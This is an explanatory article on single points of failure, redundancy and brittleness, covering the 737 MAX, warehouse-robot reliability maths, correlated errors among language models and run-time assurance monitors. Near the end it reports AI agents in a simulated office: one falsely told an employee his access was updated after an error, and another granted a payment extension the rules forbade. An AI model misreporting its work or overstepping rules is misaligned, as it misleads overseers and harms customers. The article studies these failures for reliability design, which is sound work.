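# Single points of failure and brittleness in autonomous systems: when an unreliable performer needs a supporting partner

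## What makes a task a single point of failure, and what makes automation brittle?

A single point of failure is a component, person or machine whose failure alone makes the whole task fail, because nothing else can take over. Engineers use the term for power supplies, network links and bridges, but it also applies to people, such as the only employee at a firm who knows how to run the payroll. Brittleness is a related weakness in which a system works well under the conditions its builders had in mind but fails abruptly outside them, with little warning and little chance of recovery. Both weaknesses matter for autonomous systems, which carry out tasks without continuous human control, because designers often build them so that no person has to take part. Both weaknesses contributed to the loss of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

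A bakery that delivers bread to a village every working morning can illustrate the other terms. The performer is the person or machine that mainly does a given task, in this case the van driver. A supporting partner is another person or machine able to help the performer with that task, such as a colleague who rides along and reads out the addresses. A supporting partner need not be able to do the whole job; the colleague may catch a wrong turn without having a driving licence. Reliability is the probability that a performer or system does its task correctly under stated conditions. If the bread arrives on 249 mornings out of 250, the driver's reliability is about 99.6 per cent for mornings like those. If none of them had snow, the figure doesn't show how reliable the driver would be in a hard winter. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the function, so that one failure need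 not end the task. A second driver would provide it, and so would a taxi firm willing to carry crates in an emergency. The deliveries would be brittle if the driver were new to the area, worked alone and followed a satnav with an old map. They could go perfectly for months, until the council closed a bridge and the van got stuck because the driver didn't know another road.

### Reliability and backup are separate questions

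A good record is not a safeguard, though it is easy to mistake for one. The difference shows when we compare a reliable driver, who fails on one morning in 250, with an unreliable one, who fails on 50 in 250, where each has either no stand-in or one who always delivers, but late.

| | Somebody can step in | Nobody can step in |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable driver** | Bread is late once a year | No bread once a year |
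| **Unreliable driver** | Bread is late on 50 mornings | No bread on 50 mornings |

The reliable driver without a stand-in is a single point of failure that rarely shows. For 249 mornings the deliveries look the same as they would with a stand-in, so an owner who watches only the deliveries won't find out that she lacks one until the morning the bread doesn't come. The table leaves out how much a missed delivery matters. In this case the stakes are low, because a village can do without bread for a day.

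An unreliable driver with nobody to step in is the worst case, because failures are frequent and every one is final. If nobody can notice the driver's mistakes as they happen or correct them, the delivery is also brittle. A small advantage is that the owner will hear about the problem within the week.

The comparison across the diagonal is more surprising. The unreliable driver with a stand-in gets bread to the village on all 250 mornings, one more than the reliable driver alone. This result assumes that the stand-in never fails, which is unrealistic, and the numbers change if the stand-in can fail too. Still, it shows that training the driver and finding a second one are different remedies. Training makes failures rarer, but however much the driver gets, the task still depends on one person.

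### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's response included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either one alone was enough to activate MCAS.

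*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, describes the two flights using flight recorder data. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it began again about five seconds later. The cycle paused briefly while the crew had the flaps out, then repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and all 189 people aboard died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the switches that cut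 electric power to the stabiliser, and the recorder data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The data also suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and 157 people died.

MCAS performed a small task, and one sensor was its single point of failure. The aircraft already had a redundant sensor on the other side of the nose, but the software did not compare the two.

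Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and it counted on the pilots as the backup. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted movement, override it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim at once, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Largely because of these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

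Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but on an easier problem than the accident crews faced. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that caused the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for how so many simultaneous alerts could affect a crew's response.

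The human backup worked on one flight out of three. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault. They too countered several nose-down movements. Then the captain cut the power to the stabiliser, restored it, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. Three flights are far too few to estimate pilots' reliability in this role, but they are enough to refute a safety case in which pilots respond correctly every time.

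An accident involving a single point of failure can still have several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor. An earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated, and nobody detected the error. According to the Indonesian findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the emergency procedure that the previous crew had used, so the next crew knew about neither. In PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of the Indonesian committee added that neither the flight manual nor the crew training had included information about MCAS. Several of these factors concern the pilots' role as a backup, since Boeing expected them to correct a function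 that their manual did not mention.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. When it cleared the MAX to fly again, the FAA (2020) listed seven safety issues and what Boeing had done about each. The revised software uses both sensors, which guards against activation by a failed one. It can act only once each time the sensors register a high angle of attack, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control over the nose. Boeing also made standard an alert that the two sensors disagree, which had previously worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. Pilots remain supporting partners, and they received new training and eight new or revised procedures. But the FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser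 system.

### Where the two ideas come from

Single points of failure are a concern of reliability engineering, which estimates how often systems fail and designs them to survive failures. In aviation, the FAA's fail-safe design concept requires manufacturers to consider the effects of failures and combinations of failures. Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to work out what happens if each part fails, and fault trees to work back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. Both methods suit sensors and wires better than people. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. That may help explain why Boeing's analysis relied on an assumption about the pilots.

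In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) criticized a scale that engineers commonly used to describe automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had devised it in 1978 in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Johnson and his colleagues objected that such a scale measures how well a machine works without people but leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. They called this interdependence and proposed making it the starting point of design, an approach they named Coactive Design.

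A performer who can do a task alone can still benefit from support. Colleagues who could each finish their work alone still warn one another to watch their step, or mention that it has started to rain. The authors called this soft interdependence and suggested, from their own observations and without measurements, that it separates great teams from good ones. They also observed that giving a machine more autonomy can remove support. For example, a computer might list its options when a person asks, then wait for the person to request a choice. If the designer lets it go straight on to choosing, it ranks higher on the scale of autonomy, but the person no longer sees the options and loses an opportunity to direct the choice. The machine may choose just as well as before, but when it chooses badly, a person is less likely to catch the mistake.

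The same group then turned against function allocation, the practice of assigning each whole task to either a person or a machine. The classic example is a list Paul Fitts and colleagues published in 1951 of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". In 2013, prompted by a report for the US Department of Defense, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues attacked common misconceptions about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Johnson, Bradshaw and others offered a constructive answer in a 2014 companion essay on the "Seven Cardinal Virtues" of human-machine teamwork. They argued that giving a whole task to one party introduces a single point of failure. Their reasoning applies whether that party is a human or a machine, and however good it is. If the design gives nobody else a way to contribute to the task, the task fails when that party fails. A mission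 with ten essential tasks, each assigned to one party in this way, has ten single points of failure.

Function allocation, which assigns each task to whoever does it best, may make every task as reliable as it can be, but like the bakery's training programme, it makes failures rarer without making them recoverable. A stronger defence of function allocation is that some systems can reassign tasks while work is under way. Reassignment helps only if the other party can do the task and somebody notices in time that it must be reassigned, and on paper the 737 MAX met both conditions.

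The 2014 argument shows where one failure can end a task, but not whether a partner there would be worth having. Partners take up attention and equipment, and they make mistakes too. For a task that almost never fails and does little harm when it does, such as the bread round, an owner might reasonably accept the risk.

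## How much reliability does a backup add?

Whether a partner is worth adding depends partly on how many failures it prevents, which reliability engineers can calculate from a few probabilities. Suppose a warehouse robot fetches parcels, and each job takes ten steps, such as finding the aisle, reading the label and gripping the box. The robot must get all ten right, but it gets each one right only 95 per cent of the time, and for now it has no partner.

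### Ten steps in a row

The robot gets the first step right in 95 jobs out of 100, and in 95 per cent of those it also gets the second right. It is therefore still on course after two steps with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Each further step multiplies the figure by 0.95 again. In general, if a task needs n steps with reliabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its reliability is

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

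Engineers call this a series system. The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the others. For the robot, R = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so erring on one step in twenty makes it fail at about two jobs in five. To finish 90 per cent of its jobs without help, it could err on only about one step in 95.

*Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in the software firm PTC's manual, defines a cut set as a set of events that together cause the failure at the top of a fault tree. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed to cause that failure. In the robot's fault tree, "misreads the label" and "drops the box" together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because either event alone causes the failure. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with only one event, and this job has ten of them.

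The events in a cut set are ways of failing, and one part can fail in several ways. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. In 90 per cent of failures the amplifier breaks its circuit, and the other one keeps working. In 5 per cent it short-circuits and brings down the whole system, and the handbook cautiously counts the remaining 5 per cent as doing the same. On that assumption, each amplifier is a single point of failure in a tenth of the cases where it fails, even though it has a spare. Similarly, somebody else can fetch the parcel if the robot stops in front of the shelf, but a backup is no help if the robot crushes the parcel.

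### A partner who catches some of the failures

Now suppose that a warehouse worker watches the robot. She notices 80 per cent of its failures and corrects 90 per cent of those she notices. Her coverage, the probability that she notices and successfully corrects a failure once it has occurred, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In 1,000 steps the robot fails 50 times. She notices 40 of the failures and puts 36 right, which leaves 14. If p is the robot's reliability at a step and c is the coverage, then

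step reliability = p + (1 − p) × c

With the backup, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.986, and the ten-step job succeeds with probability 0.986¹⁰, or about 87 per cent. Failed jobs drop from 40 in a hundred to 13, although the robot itself is no more reliable than before.

The formula holds only if she never spoils a step the robot got right and notices failures in time to correct them. The 80 and 90 per cent are invented for the example, and people may notice fewer failures in practice. The formula also treats each figure as fixed, which is doubtful when both partners are people. Smith (2010), in *Development of a Team Human Reliability Assessment Tool (ROCCI)*, counted about 26 techniques for estimating how reliably one person works, and proposed adjusting each person's figure for trust, communication and differences in power within the team before combining the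 figures.

### Where to put the first partner

If the warehouse can spare the worker for only one step, the list of single points of failure won't help her manager choose, since all ten steps are on it. Engineers rank parts with a measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, shows that three definitions of it agree. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the reliability of one part while the others stay the same. It is also the system's reliability when that part works minus its reliability when that part has failed:

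I = ∂R/∂pᵢ = R(part i works) − R(part i has failed)

Finally, it is the probability that the part is critical, meaning that, given the state of the other parts, the system works exactly when this part does.

A single point of failure makes the last term of the formula zero, so its importance equals the reliability of everything else. For each of the robot's steps, that is 0.95⁹, or 0.63. Making any one step a percentage point more reliable therefore makes the job 0.63 percentage points more reliable.

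Which step gets a backup matters if some steps are less reliable than others. Suppose the robot grips the box properly only 80 per cent of the time. Gripping still has an importance of 0.63, because a part's importance does not depend on its own reliability, but the importance of each of the other nine steps falls to 0.53. Rausand derives the rule that the weakest part of a series system is the most important. Even a perfect part can have high importance, though nobody can improve it, so he multiplies importance by the part's probability of failure to get its improvement potential, which is the gain from making the part perfect. This is 12.6 percentage points for gripping and 2.7 for any other step. A partner achieves only the share of this gain that her coverage allows, so the worker would add nine points at the gripping step and about two at any other.

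With all ten steps back at 0.95, one worker at one step adds 2.3 points. Workers at all ten steps add 27 points, more than ten times as much, because improving a step adds more when the other steps are more reliable.

### A full backup

A second robot that could do every step as well as the first would be a full backup. A step would then fail only if both robots failed at it, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Engineers call this a parallel system, and with reliabilities p and q the formula is

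R = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is the same as p + (1 − p) × q, the worker's formula with q in place of c. A full backup is therefore a partner whose coverage equals its own reliability. The reliability of each step rises to 0.9975, and that of the job to about 97.5 per cent. The job no longer has a single point of failure, because each minimal cut set now consists of both robots failing at the same step. The importance of the first robot's gripping falls from 0.63 to 0.05.

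The 97.5 per cent figure holds only if something notices every failure and calls the second robot. If the worker has to do that, and she notices 80 per cent of failures as before, coverage is only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the job succeeds 89 per cent of the time. The second robot then adds only two percentage points to what the worker achieved alone. In this example, the money would be better spent on noticing failures than on a more capable stand-in.

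The parallel formula also assumes that the robots fail independently, but two robots of the same make may both misread a label in bright sunlight. A failure of both the performer and its backup from one cause is called a common-cause failure. The simple beta-factor model allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each robot's failures come from causes that make both robots fail, and that the rest occur independently. If β is a tenth, shared causes make both robots fail with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Each robot also fails independently with probability 0.045, so both fail this way at the same step with probability 0.045², or about 0.002. The pair thus fails at about 0.7 per cent of steps, and the job succeeds about 93 per cent of the time.

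| Help at each step | Coverage | Step reliability | Job reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.950 | 60% |
| Worker who notices 80% of failures and corrects 90% of those | 72% | 0.986 | 87% |
| Second robot, called for 80% of failures | 76% | 0.988 | 89% |
| Second robot, always called, a tenth of failures common-cause | 86% | 0.993 | 93% |
| Second robot, always called, independent failures | 95% | 0.9975 | 97.5% |

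Only a tenth of each robot's failures have a shared cause, but these make up about five-sevenths of the pair's failures. Adding more robots of the same make would help little. A third robot would raise the job's reliability to 95 per cent, and a hundred would not raise it noticeably further, because the sunlight would blind them all. In the fault tree, bright sunlight is a minimal cut set of size one, so the system still has a single point of failure, which counting the robots would not reveal. Rausand warns that the derivative definition of Birnbaum importance is unusable here because it requires independent parts, though analysts sometimes still use the difference in system reliability between the cases where a part works and where it has failed.

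### Do independently written programs fail independently?

The parallel formula works best for parts that wear out, because two bearings rarely wear through at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same is not true of software design faults. Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a second copy is no backup against them. Engineers therefore tried N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs from one specification and a vote decides between the outputs. The vote also detects errors, since a disagreement shows that something is wrong, and the majority supplies a replacement. If three versions are each right 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time.

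Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that the million tests corresponded to about twenty years of use.

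Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such tests, according to the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report (z = 100.51). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line not only when the angle between them is zero but also when it is 180 degrees. Attending different universities did not keep the students from making the same mistakes, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

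Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, careful testing would make each version more reliable but increase β, the share of its remaining failures that are common-cause. A β measured on rough early versions would then be too low for the finished ones.

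The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Proponents of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccurate statements. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability the most critical systems need. Failures at that level are so rare that observing enough joint failures would take too long.

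### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code, have made second versions and second opinions easy to get. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million trials. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and got 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 trials, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

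Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the remaining programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, as we would expect if most of their members shared a mistake.

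In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems and simulated votes among the programs. Five-program votes raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24 per cent. Asking for unconventional solutions, or varying the prompt in other ways, made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs.

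No combination of models beat the best single model, though the team did not test the largest commercial ones. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, 27 programs never failed, so no vote could improve on them either. Voting mainly helps people who can't tell in advance which program is best.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Random picking is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

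Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for tempting answers. They measured how similar two models are by how much space a program saves when it compresses their writing together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, shared errors averaged 0.17 among the most similar pairs and 0.09 among the least similar. A dissimilar partner may therefore halve the shared errors, but it does not remove them.

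It is less clear whether the problem grows as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer of their failures with other models. Both could be right, because Kim's team counted identical wrong answers and Nogueira's team counted programs that failed the same tests.

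#### How much is a second opinion worth?

Developers also use language models as judges of other models' work, often in panels. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows mathematically that adding judges soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts, which was worth about 2.6 judges but still outperformed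 each of its members.

A majority vote can also miss a right answer that one member of the group gave, because voting doesn't identify which member to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

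Running the same model again is the simplest backup, but it appears to be a poor one. *MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, put each question to a model twice with different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second attempt was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a success. A model that checks its own answers has a similar weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than the others'. Repeating the check doesn't help with an error that the checker accepts every time, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling on what a series of such checks can achieve.

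Some evidence is more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models make different kinds of errors when they check other systems' work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional things as required, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to overlook missing steps. Measured correlations also depend on how answers are graded. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies answered 41 questions, and their results correlated at 0.43 under one grading method and 0.21 under another. A faulty answer key can mark several models' correct answers wrong on the same questions, so some published correlations may be too high.

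For forecasts, people may give better second opinions than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people. However, the human figure comes from other research, and surprising outcomes push the errors of any group of forecasters in the same direction, so the comparison can't show how much better a human partner would be.

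We can apply the judges' correlation of 0.39 to the warehouse example, although nobody measured it on robots. Two robots that each fail at 5 per cent of steps would then fail together at 2.1 per cent of steps (0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95). The second robot would catch 58 per cent of the first's failures, and the job would succeed 81 per cent of the time. With the worker, who caught 72 per cent of the failures, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time. A less capable partner can be the better backup if its failures coincide less often with the performer's.

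### A backup that works differently

Control engineers reached a similar conclusion about machines that steer themselves. In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller stands by to take over from a complex one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates this design to about twenty years earlier. The complex controller performs better, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes as opaque to traditional formal analysis. The simple controller does less, but engineers can verify it. Because the two work in different ways, a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Designs of this kind are called run-time assurance because they protect the system while it runs.

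*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two further parts, a monitor that detects when the system is about to violate its safety limits and a switch that hands over control. The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over, not whether the complex controller's decisions are good.

Suppose a neural network drives the warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes. If the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from top speed. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot can travel another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller whenever a shelf is within 3 metres, and earlier if the brakes take time to respond.

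To switch in time, the monitor needs accurate measurements of the robot's position and speed, a forecast of where it could be by the next check, and a way to identify the states from which the simple controller can recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* treats this switching logic as the key challenge of the design, and its system calculates at runtime which states the vehicle could soon reach.

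The set of recoverable states can change with the conditions. On a dusty floor where the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so if the monitor switches at 3 metres, the robot hits the shelf. The manager could set the limit at 5 metres for every floor, but the monitor would then take control from the neural network earlier than necessary on clean floors. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid this trade-off for mobile robots. Their system chooses among several simple controllers and calculates the recoverable states for the current conditions as it runs. In their tests, it stayed safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was one that had learned by imitation.

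Engineers disagree about whether a backup must be verified in advance. Some verify the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic beforehand. Others have the system calculate a safe path during operation and keep the latest one ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The second approach allows more capable backups, but it needs a model of the vehicle accurate enough to predict where each path leads.

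A dissimilar backup does not remove common causes of failure that lie outside the controllers. If the neural network, the monitor and the braking controller all rely on one distance sensor, a wrong reading can make all three fail, much as the 737 MAX's software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Simplex also keeps the system safe without ensuring that it finishes the job. A robot that has braked in front of a shelf has harmed nothing, but it hasn't fetched the parcel, so it has failed in the ten-step calculation. The design suits steps such as driving, where engineers can define the danger and calculate when recovery is still possible. They can't calculate an equivalent of stopping distance for a misread label, so that step still needs a partner who notices the mistake.

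## Why does automation that usually works break at its limits?

The warehouse calculations assumed 95 per cent reliability for every step on every day. A figure like that is an average over the conditions in which it was measured. Two robots with the same average can still respond very differently when conditions change.

Suppose two robots each read 95 per cent of parcel labels correctly. The erratic robot misreads one label in twenty at random, whatever the parcel looks like. The brittle robot misreads every label covered by plastic film, which is 5 per cent of them, and reads all the others correctly. Then a large supplier starts wrapping its goods, and the share of labels under film rises to 40 per cent. The erratic robot still reads 95 per cent of labels correctly, but the brittle robot now reads only 60 per cent, although the robot itself has not changed.

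If a share s₁ of cases occurs in a condition where the performer's reliability is r₁, a share s₂ in a condition where it is r₂, and so on, then

average reliability = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …

The erratic robot's reliability is 0.95 on labels with or without film, so its average is 0.95 whatever the share of each. The brittle robot's reliability is 1 on labels without film and 0 on labels with it, so its average equals the share of labels without film. No one can distinguish the two robots from a test that reports only the average.

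The brittle robot can be better to work with than the erratic one. If the manager knows about the film, the worker can read the wrapped parcels herself and leave the rest to the robot. With the erratic robot, she would have to check every label because any of them could be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. If an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify, they can fix the cause or keep those tasks away from it, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. But somebody first has to find out which tasks are in the set.

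### Woods on brittleness

David Woods, an engineering researcher at Ohio State University, has developed a theory of why systems collapse at their limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he argues that every system has limits because its resources are finite and its surroundings keep changing. A limit can be sharp or blurred, it can move, and the people in charge often misjudge where it is.

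He calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise challenges its boundaries. His example is a hospital emergency department after a disaster with many casualties. It can't treat everyone in the usual way, so the staff bring in other resources, change their priorities and work differently.

Slides hosted by the FAA (2022) distinguish this ability from robustness, which means coping with a wider range of disturbances that the designers have modelled well. Training the brittle robot on wrapped parcels would make it more robust, but it might still fail on the first white-on-black label if nobody had anticipated one.

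Woods stresses that events at the boundary surprise whoever modelled the system, as well as being rare. This makes the formula for average reliability less useful, because it requires a list of conditions and their shares. An engineer can add wrapped parcels to the list after the supplier's change, but she can't add a condition that nobody has thought of.

The theory rests mostly on case studies from hospitals, military history and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. These help explain how systems collapse but don't give the probability that a particular machine will.

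### Four mechanisms

Designers build assumptions into a system, and the system keeps acting on them after they have become false. MCAS, the software on the 737 MAX, treated a single sensor's reading as correct even when it was wildly wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. If it stores the results in a lookup table, the table has no entry for a situation that never came up in training. People can also keep acting on assumptions that no longer hold. Woods cites the Columbia accident, before which NASA, under pressure to keep flying, discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries.

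A performer that can't check its own result also has no reason to stop after an error. The brittle robot misreads an address and sends the parcel to the wrong place. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure by an AI agent in a simulated office. An employee with read-only access to an administrative program asked for permission to make changes in it. The agent established that he qualified and tried to grant the permission, but the software returned an error because he already had some access. The agent should have removed the old permission before granting the new one. Instead it told him that it had updated his access.

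In that case, anyone watching could have seen an error message. In another trial, an agent for an insurance company looked up a customer's payment history, which showed two extensions in the past year, the most the rules allowed. It then granted her a third. Every software command worked, so a supervisor watching only for error messages would have missed the mistake.

The third mechanism is the lack of any signal that a limit is near. Larwood and his colleagues suggest that a system could notify its operator when it reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for, but they warn that the edge may be hard to detect. Another possible signal is the performer's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the brittle robot attaches "95 per cent sure" to every reading. While film covers 5 per cent of labels, this score is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the success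 rate. But it doesn't help the worker decide which labels to check, because right and wrong readings get the same score. She needs discrimination, meaning higher scores for right readings than for wrong ones. Once film covers 40 per cent of labels, the score is no longer calibrated either.

#### How compensation hides trouble

The fourth mechanism is compensation, in which a person or machine makes up for a growing problem and so hides it. Suppose the warehouse handles 1,000 parcels a day, and the worker reads the labels covered by film without telling anyone. She has time to read 100 a day.

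| Labels under film | Labels she reads | Labels she still has time for | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

The number of wrapped parcels can double without causing a single failure. After that, every additional one causes a failure. A manager who looks only at failures sees no difference between the first two rows, although in the second the worker has no time to spare. Woods calls this state saturation and proposes measuring how much capacity a system has left to handle the next problem, instead of waiting for failures. If the problem keeps growing after that capacity runs out, responses come too slowly to keep up, which he calls decompensation.

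Machines compensate too. If one of the robot's wheels wears down, its controller can steer a little further to the other side each week. The robot drives straight until the steering can turn no further, then drifts off course and hits a shelf.

Managers can easily underrate the work of compensating for a system's limits because it prevents failures. In the abstract of a plenary lecture, Woods reports a repeated empirical finding that systems are more brittle as designed than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often because other people fill the gaps. A manager who sees no failures may conclude that the warehouse doesn't need the worker. If he moves her elsewhere while film still covers 50 labels a day, the warehouse will immediately have 50 failures a day. Woods notes that some companies that run large computer systems accept small failures during normal operation because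 these show where the limits are and which skills people need to respond.

### How long a task can AI agents complete?

Researchers can measure these weaknesses in AI agents by giving an agent the same task many times. One widely used measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work.

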